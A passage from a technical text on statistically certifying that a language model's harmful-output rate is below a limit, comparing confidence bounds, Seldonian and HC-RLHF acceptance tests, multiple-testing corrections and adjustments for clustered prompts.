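at confidence 1 − δ. With no failures in the running example, this reaches 0.1% only after about 1.5 million trials, 500 times as many as the exact bound needs. The inequality has to hold even for scores that vary as much as possible, with half at 0 and half at 1, so its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Harmful responses at a rate of 0.1% vary far less than that, and the exact bound, which takes this into account, shrinks in proportion to 1/n when there are no failures.

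Hoeffding's inequality is reasonable when the judge returns graded scores, since the Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no judgments. Even then, the empirical Bernstein bound is usually better for rare harms, because it uses the variance observed in the sample. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, apply both Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound to coding and web-browsing agents. With their version of the empirical Bernstein bound, a test that found no harm would need 12,284 trials to support an upper bound of 0.1%.

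On coding tasks, where 14.2% of outputs were unsafe, they report an upper bound of 17.1% from Hoeffding and 15.7% from empirical Bernstein. But both of their formulas give about 18.1% for the 1,200 tasks they describe. Unless they scored many more outputs than there were tasks, the advantage they report for empirical Bernstein does not follow from the formulas.

Zhang and Kang also propose a conformal bound, which is the 95th percentile of the observed scores. If every score is 0 or 1, that percentile is 0 when at most 5% of the responses are harmful, so a model with 3% harmful responses would normally get a bound of zero. The percentile predicts the score of the next response, with a 5% chance of error. It does not bound the rate of harmful output, so it is unsuitable for certifying that rate.

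### The normal approximation

The formula in most textbooks, and in many papers on language models, comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. It puts the upper end of the interval at

m + z √( m(1 − m) / n ),

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to quantify the precision of their evaluations, and Bowyer and colleagues cite that paper among those that recommend this interval.

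If there are no failures, m is 0 and the interval has zero width, so even a single harmless response would give an upper bound of zero. Most testers would notice that error, but the formula also misleads after one failure, when the result looks plausible. For 1 failure in 2,995 trials, it gives an upper bound of 0.088%, which is below the limit, while the exact bound is 0.16%. A tester using the formula would pass a model with a true rate of 0.1% about 20% of the time, four times the stated error.

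Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations to measure how often nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contain a model's true accuracy. Each evaluation had between 3 and 100 questions, and they drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. The intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The researchers consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples.

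That is true of ordinary accuracy scores, but for rare harms the number of failures matters more than the number of trials. Brown and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The coverage of the nominal 95% interval (the share of samples whose interval contains the true rate) rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial moves the upper end of the interval for samples with exactly one failure from just above 0.5% to just below it. The intervals for those samples, about 15% of the total, therefore no longer contain the true rate.

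The approximation is accurate enough when there are dozens of violations. For 80 violations in 1,000 questions, the scale of the Chinese output test, it gives an upper bound of 9.4%, and the exact method gives 9.6%.

### Is the exact bound too cautious?

Statisticians often advise against the Clopper-Pearson interval because it contains the true rate more often than required, which makes it wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. They prefer the Wilson interval, which also starts from the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so its width is still sensible at zero failures. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, along with Bayesian intervals. They judge intervals by whether coverage is close to 95%, which is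 the right standard for comparing benchmark scores.

A certificate falls under the exception that Brown and colleagues allow for, because a regulator who accepts a 5% chance of passing a model at the limit has not agreed to 7%. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), the advantage of exact intervals is that users do not risk coverage below the stated level. The exact method also wastes very little in the running example, since a model at the limit passes the 2,995-trial test 4.996% of the time, just under the allowed 5%. The one-sided Wilson bound would require only 2,703 clean trials, but a model at the limit would pass that test 6.7% of the time.

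### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is known about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The 95% bound is the value below which 95% of the updated distribution lies. Unlike a confidence level, the updated distribution gives a probability that the model's rate is under the limit, as long as readers accept the prior.

With a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the zero-failure test needs 2,994 trials, one fewer than the exact bound requires. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also call uninformative, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and with it about 1,920 trials without a failure are enough. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that shorter test about 15% of the time.

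Priors that use real information can move the bound much further. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. With a prior built around the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, the same data give an upper bound of 0.11%. The prior lowers the bound by a factor of 16, though it carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients.

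Winkler and colleagues think people should use an informative prior, one that reflects what they already know. They point out that a uniform prior is absurd for a rare side effect, because it gives even odds that the risk is above 50%. The same objection applies to a language model with safety training. An informative prior is probably the better choice when a developer is deciding internally where to focus testing. For a certificate, though, the developer would choose the prior and benefit from the result, so a regulator would have good reason to insist on a method that doesn't use a prior.

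| Method | 95% bound for 0 in 520 | Clean trials needed for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a model at exactly 0.1% passes that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1 | 99.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.37% | about 1,920 | 15% |
| Wilson | 0.52% | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.57% | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.57% | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.4% | 12,284 | almost 0 |
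| Hoeffding | 5.4% | about 1.5 million | almost 0 |

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations, whichever method produced it. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate made the disorder seem less likely, so using the bound was not cautious. In the same way, a tester who overstated how often the judge flags harmless responses would underestimate how often the model produces harmful ones.

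### The price of passing

The 2,995-trial test protects the public from a model at or above the limit, but it gives much less protection to a developer whose model is under the limit, because one failure is enough to reject it. A model with a rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is about 74%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a rate of about 0.0035%, roughly one twenty-eighth of the limit.

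A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is over the limit, so a tester may be tempted to test again, or to test several candidate models and keep the one that passes. Either practice raises the chance of a false pass unless the tester corrects for it.

Developers can respond by training for a rate well below 0.1%, which makes the model somewhat less helpful, or by running a larger test that tolerates some failures. A model with a harmful output rate of exactly 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing each test in this table.

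| Trials | Failures allowed | Passes at 0.05% | Passes at 0.025% | Passes at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 6,294 | 2 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 19,439 | 12 | 82% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The best choice depends on the failure rate the developer expects the model to have. If that rate is 0.01%, allowing two failures raises the chance of passing from 74% to 97% and roughly doubles the number of trials, which seems worthwhile if a failed test means months of retraining. If the rate is 0.05%, a developer who wants at least an 80% chance of passing needs the test in the last row, which takes more than six times as many trials as the one in the first. If people have to judge every response, training the model further may be cheaper than running that many trials.

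Larger tests also allow a higher observed failure rate. A test with 6,294 trials allows two failures, or 0.03%, while one with 19,439 allows 12, or 0.06%. As the sample grows, the highest observed rate that still passes approaches the limit, so training does not have to reduce the failure rate as far below it.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur, in a single-author preprint from July 2026, approaches sample size from a different direction. Instead of limiting how often a bad model passes, Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone's belief between a higher rate, p, and a lower one, rp. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

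Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]^n.

A clean result multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ, which was 0.77 in the earlier case of 520 prompts. The preprint's examples mostly use r = 0.5. For the same two rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, the 2,995 clean trials in the running example give Λ = 0.22, the 5.0% chance of passing at the limit divided by the 22.4% chance at half the limit.

To bring Λ down to a threshold τ, the tester needs approximately

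n = −ln τ / ( p(1 − r) ).

The required sample grows as 1/p, as it did for the confidence bound. Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). At even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. This makes the reasoning explicit, but it requires a prior, which a confidence level does not.

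The preprint's table of claims combines the two approaches. Each column is a value of the higher rate p, with r = 0.5, and each entry is a number of clean trials.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 95% upper bound | any | any | any | any |
| Odds of the higher rate halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
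| Odds of the higher rate cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the higher rate cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These numbers are correct, but the surrounding text slightly overstates the requirement as more than 2,995 prompts, when 2,995 are enough. Kaur compares the table with eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed for a rate of 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

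The table leaves out the probability of a clean result, which makes its lower rows look much more attainable than they are. When the higher rate is twice the acceptable rate, the chance of a clean result at the higher rate is about the square of the chance at the acceptable rate. Λ is the first chance divided by the second, so it roughly equals the probability that a model at the acceptable rate passes. A hundredfold cut in the odds therefore requires a test that such a model passes about 1% of the time. A laboratory that ran 9,204 trials on a model at 0.05% would almost certainly see a failure, and even a model at 0.01% would have only a 40% chance of a clean result.

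### Rates too low for a feasible benchmark

Reading the formula in the other direction gives the lowest rate that a clean result can say anything useful about. With at most N trials, that rate is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / ( N(1 − r) ).

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and requires only that the odds be halved, which gives a p_min of about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that laboratories should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for harms rarer than this and rely on other kinds of evidence.

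The conclusion holds for a given N, but the choice of N depends on an assumed budget. A laboratory that could generate and judge a million independent responses would have a boundary ten times lower. The result also applies to only one scoring rule at a time. A stricter judge counts more responses as harmful, which can raise the rate above the boundary, but the certificate then covers a different event.

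Below a certain rate, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a single failure is also stronger evidence than a clean result. At 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results favour the lower rate in that case, because a model at 1% would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

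Safety reports often claim that a new model is safer than the last one, which can take many more prompts to show than that the new model is under a limit. Kaur calculates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful output rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, at a one-sided 5% error rate. Bounding one model's rate at 1% takes only 299 prompts if none of them produces harmful output.

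Part of this gap arises because the comparison is designed to have at least an 80% chance of success, while the 299-prompt test gives a model with a 0.5% rate only about a 22% chance of passing. Raising that chance to at least 80% takes about 1,940 prompts with 12 failures allowed, compared with 7,358 prompts across the two models for the comparison. The remaining factor of about four arises because the comparison also has to estimate the old model's rate, whereas the limit is a fixed number. At the running example's rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the comparison needs about 37,000 prompts for each model.

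These sample sizes, including Kaur's, assume that the trials are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. This makes a test with no harmful outputs more likely at any given rate of harmful output, so 2,995 related prompts support a weaker claim than 2,995 independent ones.

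## Accepting or rejecting a trained model on a held-out test

A developer can accept a candidate model for release if its upper confidence bound is at or below the stated limit, and reject it otherwise. The stated error rate holds only if the test results had no influence on which model the developer tested. Developers can easily violate this condition, because they train many versions of a model and want to know how each one scores. We again assume that trials are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

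### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general design for learning algorithms that test their own output before returning it. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated chance of error, δ. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

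P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the running example, g would be the harmful-output rate minus 0.1%, and δ would be 5%. The algorithm usually works in four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train one candidate on the first part, aiming for a model that is likely to pass the coming test.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g from the second part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

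The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps. Training can use any method, even an unreliable one, because a bad candidate will probably fail the test.

Thomas and colleagues tested the design on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, counting a new dosing policy as unsafe if it made low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned unsafe policies, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned an unsafe policy, but with little data it mostly kept the original one, and it needed between one and five months of data to find an improvement.

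The original policy was a safe fallback in that experiment because the algorithm only had to avoid doing worse than that policy. When the requirement is a fixed limit on harm, an older model may be further over the limit than the rejected candidate. The framework counts "no solution found" as a safe outcome, but this is true only if the developer then releases nothing or falls back on a model that has itself passed the test.

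### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the Lagrange multiplier of Safe RLHF but tightens the limit on mean cost. With the threshold written as τ, it requires

mean cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The extra term is deliberately pessimistic. A candidate whose mean cost is exactly τ would nearly always fail a test that adds a margin for sampling error, so training has to aim lower. The size of the margin is

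K(δ) = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the number of samples in a training batch, n is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t is a percentile of Student's t distribution (about 1.3 in both terms when δ is 10%). The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because they worked well in practice. They wanted a generous margin because training evaluates the model on the same prompts again and again, which makes it look better on them than it would on new ones.

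With the published settings, K is about 0.5 if B counts all 128 responses that the four processors scored at each step, so the mean cost has to be half a standard deviation below the threshold. The safety test with 4,000 prompts needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, about a twenty-fourth as large.

For the safety test, the developer samples the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model, and computes

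mean cost + t × standard deviation / √n.

HC-RLHF returns the candidate if this bound is at or below τ. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero without first subtracting τ from the costs, which is correct only when τ is zero.)

The proof is short.

1. HC-RLHF makes a mistake only when it returns a model whose true mean cost is above τ.
2. It returns a model only when the upper bound is at or below τ.
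3. So whenever it makes a mistake, the bound is below the true mean cost.
4. For a model trained without the test prompts, that happens with probability at most δ.

The argument does not depend on K, the multiplier, or the quality of the training, though these affect how often HC-RLHF returns a model at all.

In their proof, Chittepu and colleagues also conclude that the candidate itself meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, but this does not follow. Even if training produced a candidate over the limit every time, the theorem would still hold, because at δ = 0.1 the test would reject at least 90% of those candidates.

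### The HC-RLHF experiments

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. For each run, they drew 1,000 prompts at random, with replacement, from the same pool (bootstrap resampling). None of the 30 returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out set.

Even if those runs were independent, 0 failures in 30 would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the 10% that δ allows. Bootstrap samples from one pool overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so a test that approved every model would have produced the same result. A more informative experiment would run the test on models slightly over the limit and count how many it accepts.

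A separate experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the safety test.

| Threshold on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Each entry is a single run, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run is too few to estimate a failure rate. The pattern is what one would expect from the two constraints. Safe RLHF trains the model to meet the threshold itself, so a slightly higher cost on new prompts puts the model over, while HC-RLHF trains it to stay well below the threshold. A developer could probably get much the same effect by using a stricter threshold when training with Safe RLHF.

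The guarantee also doesn't depend on HC-RLHF's training. It would apply equally to a Safe RLHF model, or another company's model, that passed the same test on fresh prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which proposes a different kind of guarantee, says that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. This is true in the sense that the test can reject such a model but can't bring it under the limit.

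The pessimistic constraint did not seem to make the models less helpful. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the HC-RLHF version of Llama for helpfulness 55 times and the Safe RLHF version 30 times. For harmlessness, it preferred the HC-RLHF version 46 times and the Safe RLHF version 29 times, with 25 ties. Two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence at best that the HC-RLHF version is more harmless.

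### What passing the test guarantees

Passing the HC-RLHF test is evidence that a model's mean cost, according to the learned cost model, is low on prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. It does not bound how often a judge would find the model's responses harmful in deployment.

As the discussion of training showed, a model can have a low mean cost and still produce many harmful responses. In these experiments, the cost model itself classed 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe, depending on the language model. The remaining 1% to 3% is 10 to 30 times the limit in the running example, though the test prompts are more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

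The meaning of "safe" is also less clear than in Safe RLHF. There, safety labels fixed the zero point of the cost scale, but Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero is. A threshold of −9 is stricter than one of −4, but neither corresponds to a known level of harm.

The test also assumes that the average score in the sample follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on such approximations. The approximation is usually good with 4,000 scores. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It avoids the approximation but requires scores with a known minimum and maximum.

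A developer who wants to certify the harmful-output rate can keep the four steps and replace the cost with the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The developer must also replace the t-test with the Clopper-Pearson bound, because the t-test can exceed the allowed error rate δ. With 4,000 prompts, a limit of 0.1% and δ = 10%, the t-test would accept a model with two harmful responses, and a model exactly at the limit would pass 24% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows at most one harmful response, and the same model would pass 9% of the time. At the 5% error rate of the running example, 4,000 prompts are enough for a certificate only if none of the responses is harmful.

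Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee requires the prompts to stay the same between training and deployment. They warn that prompts rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

### RAD and constraints on the worst responses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD that compares the new model's whole distribution of costs, rather than only the mean, with the reference model's. The new model's costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if they are lower at every percentile, including the median and the 99th.

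Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a softer constraint. It adds up the gaps at the positions where the new model is better, ignores the positions where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a set amount, 10 in the experiments. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and +120 in the rest. The total gap is 10.8, which satisfies the constraint even though one response in ten is much worse and the mean cost has risen to 1.2. The paper's guarantee therefore applies only when such reversals vanish, which the researchers say typically happens as training converges.

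RAD can also weight the positions. Giving all the weight to the worst responses makes it more relevant to a limit on harm. One version uses the average cost of the worst 10% of responses, known in financial risk management as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each method and used the cost model to classify the responses.

| Training | Responses classed as safe |
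|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight near the 90th percentile only | 88% |
| RAD, weight on the worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% |

Two of the seven RAD models had a lower average than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD models as consistently safer than the baselines. The CVaR version had only a small advantage on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had been trained on. GPT-4o-mini rated its responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and less harmless in 24.9%, and the rest were ties.

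CVaR can bound the harmful-output rate. If the worst 10% of responses have an average cost below zero, then fewer than 10% can have a cost above zero. For a limit of 0.1%, the average would have to cover the worst 0.1% of responses, which are too rare to learn from in an ordinary training batch. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) takes a related approach, using chance constraints to limit the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average cost. A model trained under any of these constraints still needs a held-out test.

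### The share of accepted models that are unsafe

Even when a test has a 95% confidence guarantee, most of the models it accepts can be over the limit. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 candidates. Of these, 50 have a harmful-output rate of about 0.023% and pass the 2,995-trial test half the time. The other 950 are just over the limit of 0.1% and pass 5% of the time. On average, the test accepts 25 models under the limit and 47.5 over it, so 65.5% of the accepted models are over the limit.

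The test met its guarantee, since only 4.75% of the 1,000 tests accepted an unsafe model. But the public only sees the models that passed, and the share of unsafe models among those is higher than 4.75%.

The share of unsafe models depends heavily on what developers submit.

| Safe candidates in 1,000 | Safe models accepted | Unsafe models accepted | Unsafe share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
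| 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 65.5% |
| 500 | 250 | 25 | 9.1% |
| 950 | 475 | 2.5 | 0.5% |

The 950 unsafe models in the first example are a hard case because they are as close to the limit as an unsafe model can be. If their rate were 0.2% instead, each would pass only 0.25% of the time, and under 9% of the accepted models would be unsafe. But it is realistic for many models to be near the limit. Lagrangian training raises helpfulness until the constraint binds, so a developer who sets the training threshold equal to the stated limit should expect a rate just above or below it. Training under a pessimistic constraint moves candidates away from the limit. The theorem doesn't require this, but it may do more than the test to keep unsafe models out of use.

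Researchers sometimes blur the distinction too. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) certify image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to cause a wrong answer. They define a model as safe at a given level if the probability of declaring its risk acceptable when it isn't is below a set value. They then restate this, "loosely speaking", as a high probability that the model's risk is acceptable. In the table, that probability ranges from 34.5% to 99.5% with the same test.

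### Testing several candidates

A developer whose candidate fails will usually train another one and test again. Suppose that ten candidates are all just over the limit and each faces a separate test with a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

The HC-RLHF theorem covers a single run, so the guarantee no longer holds if a developer reruns the algorithm until it returns a model. If each run independently had a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, the δ used in the HC-RLHF experiments, the chance of getting at least one unsafe model in ten runs would be 65%, and with unlimited runs one would eventually pass.

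The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. It works because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. For ten candidates, each test has to run at 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the number of clean trials required from 2,995 to 5,296.

| Candidates | Error allowed per test | Clean trials for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a model at 0.01% passes |
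|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 7,598 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9,899 | 37% |

The sample size for each test grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the correction adds relatively few responses per test. The judge still has to label 52,960 responses in total if there are ten candidates with 5,296 responses each. The candidates can all answer the same prompts, since the correction doesn't require them to be independent, as long as the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results.

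A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can halve the allowance each time, using 2.5% on the first test, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then requires 3,688 clean trials, and each later test requires about 693 more than the one before.

Picking one candidate before the test is usually more efficient. The developer compares all ten on separate selection prompts and submits only the favourite, so the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison can use graded costs or any other rough guide, because the certificate doesn't depend on it. Seldonian algorithms separate candidate selection from the safety test in this way.

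Candidates sometimes have a natural order, for example when they come from training with progressively weaker penalties on harm. The developer can then fix the order in advance and test each model at the full 5% significance level, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure. The developer may release any model that passed. An unsafe model can be released only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

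No correction for multiple testing is necessary when a model must pass every one of several tests. Feng and colleagues certify a classifier only if it passes under every setting that the attacker could choose. An unsafe classifier is too risky under at least one setting and must pass that test to be certified, so the chance of certifying it is no greater than with a single test. For a language model, the settings might be ten types of jailbreak. Requiring a model to pass every test does make good models more likely to be rejected. A model with a harmful output rate of 0.01% on every type would pass all ten tests of 2,995 trials each only about 5% of the time.

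### Reusing the test prompts

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. If a developer runs 20 checkpoints through the test and releases one that passes, each checkpoint is a candidate. If the checkpoints were independent and all just over the limit, the chance that at least one would falsely pass would be 64%. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the actual chance is normally between 5% and 64%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates covers the worst case and requires 5,989 clean trials for each.

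The correction fails if the developer uses the test results to improve the model. Suppose a model always gives a harmful response to 0.5% of prompts and never to the rest. A test with 2,995 prompts finds about 15 of these prompts. The developer adds those 15 to the training data, the model learns to refuse them, and a second run on the same test finds no harmful responses. If the model has learned nothing more general, its harmful-output rate is still about 0.5%, five times the limit.

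Dividing δ by two for the two attempts doesn't help, because the test prompts influenced the second model. Depending on which prompts the test contained, the developer could in principle have produced any of a huge number of models, and the correction would have to account for all of them. Thomas and colleagues make a similar calculation when they reject an alternative to their framework that would let an algorithm return any model the data suggest is safe. Under that alternative, the chance of an unsafe result can be as high as δ multiplied by the number of possible models.

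Using fresh test prompts for every attempt avoids this problem, though the developer must still correct for the number of attempts. If good prompts are too expensive to replace, an outside tester can keep them secret and report only "pass" or "fail". If the developer stops at the first pass, then before each new attempt they have learned from the test only that all the earlier attempts failed. The prompts can't influence the next candidate in any other way, so the tester can reuse them for ten planned attempts, for example, with the ordinary correction for ten. This argument no longer holds if the tester reveals a prompt the model failed on, or even the number of failures.

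A certificate should state how many candidates the developer tested, how the developer chose among them, and whether anyone involved in training had seen the test prompts. A regulator who sees only the final test result cannot tell whether the developer passed on the first attempt or the twentieth.

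## Allowing for related prompts and repeated responses

The 2,995 clean trials in the running example support a limit of 0.1% only if they are independent, and trials in most safety tests are not. Benchmark developers write a template, such as a role-play scene with a gap for the dangerous request, and fill the gap in 25 ways. Testers often sample several responses to each prompt. Each further result from the same template or prompt adds less evidence than the first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for counting such repeats as independent.

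### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of related trials, such as the variants of one template or the responses to one prompt. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

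When ρ = 0, variants of the same template are no more alike in outcome than any other prompts, and when ρ = 1, they either all fail or all pass.

For rare harms, ρ is easier to interpret as a conditional probability. Once one variant of a template has failed, the chance that another variant also fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, that chance is 10.1%, about a hundred times the usual rate, so at this failure rate even a correlation of 0.1 describes closely related prompts.

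The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the variance of the measured rate. For clusters of m trials each, it is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because every trial has m − 1 relatives and each of them adds ρ. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur takes 25 variants per template and ρ = 0.1 as an example, which gives a design effect of 3.4. In the running example, 3,000 prompts from 120 templates would then be worth only about 880 independent ones. Supporting the 0.1% limit would take 2,995 × 3.4, or roughly 10,200 prompts from 408 templates.

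Measured design effects can be larger than that. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individuals, drew 20 responses to each prompt and found ρ = 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller compared standard errors on ordinary capability tests with and without a correction for clustering. On MGSM, which has the same 250 questions in ten languages, the corrected error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the corrected error was about three times as large, for a design effect of about 9. These results show that values of ρ well above 0.1 are common, but they don't establish what ρ is for rare harms, because none of these outcomes is one.

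### The beta-binomial model

The design effect describes variance, but a zero-failure test depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which variance alone does not determine. Kaur therefore calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model for the actual calculation.

The model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread set by ρ. The probability that all m variants of a template are harmless is then

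Π (from j = 0 to m − 1) [ 1 − p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ) ].

Each factor is the chance that the next variant is harmless after j harmless ones. The first variant fails with probability p. With ρ = 0.1, the 25th fails with probability 0.27p if the other 24 were harmless, so it adds about a quarter as much evidence as the first. Together the 25 variants provide as much evidence as 12.3 independent prompts, while the design effect gives 7.4.

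| ρ | Design effect | Clean prompts for a 0.1% limit, by design effect | Same, by beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 3,714 | 3,350 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 10,183 | 6,075 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 38,935 | 19,625 |
| 1 | 25 | 74,875 | 74,875 |

The beta-binomial test needs far fewer prompts at ρ = 0.1, but that reduction depends on the failure rates following a beta distribution. Suppose that about 1% of templates fail on a tenth of their variants and the rest never fail. The mean is still 0.1% and ρ is 0.1, but the test now needs 8,100 clean prompts. A tester who had stopped at 6,075 would have a 10.5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. No pattern with the same mean and ρ requires more than 8,100, so the 10,200 from the design effect is a safe figure for a clean test, as long as ρ is right.

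The effective sample size is harder to use once there are failures. If 10,200 prompts draw two harmful responses, dividing both numbers by 3.4 gives 0.59 failures in 3,000 trials. The Clopper-Pearson bound is defined only for whole numbers of failures and trials. Most software will still return a bound for 0.59 failures, because the beta distribution accepts fractional parameters, but that bound no longer has the exact guarantee.

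Kaur's template includes both the Clopper-Pearson bound on the raw counts and a bound that models the clustering. The certificate should use the adjusted bound, since the raw one is too low when results on related prompts are correlated. A tester fitting a beta-binomial model should use the raw count of failures in each cluster. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns against estimating a rate for each prompt and then fitting a beta distribution to those estimates. With few responses per prompt, the estimates are very noisy and the result can be overconfident.

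### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap finds the upper bound by resampling instead of using the beta distribution. The tester randomly draws as many templates as the test contains, with replacement, keeping all the variants of each template together, and then recomputes the failure rate. The tester repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting failure rates as the upper bound.

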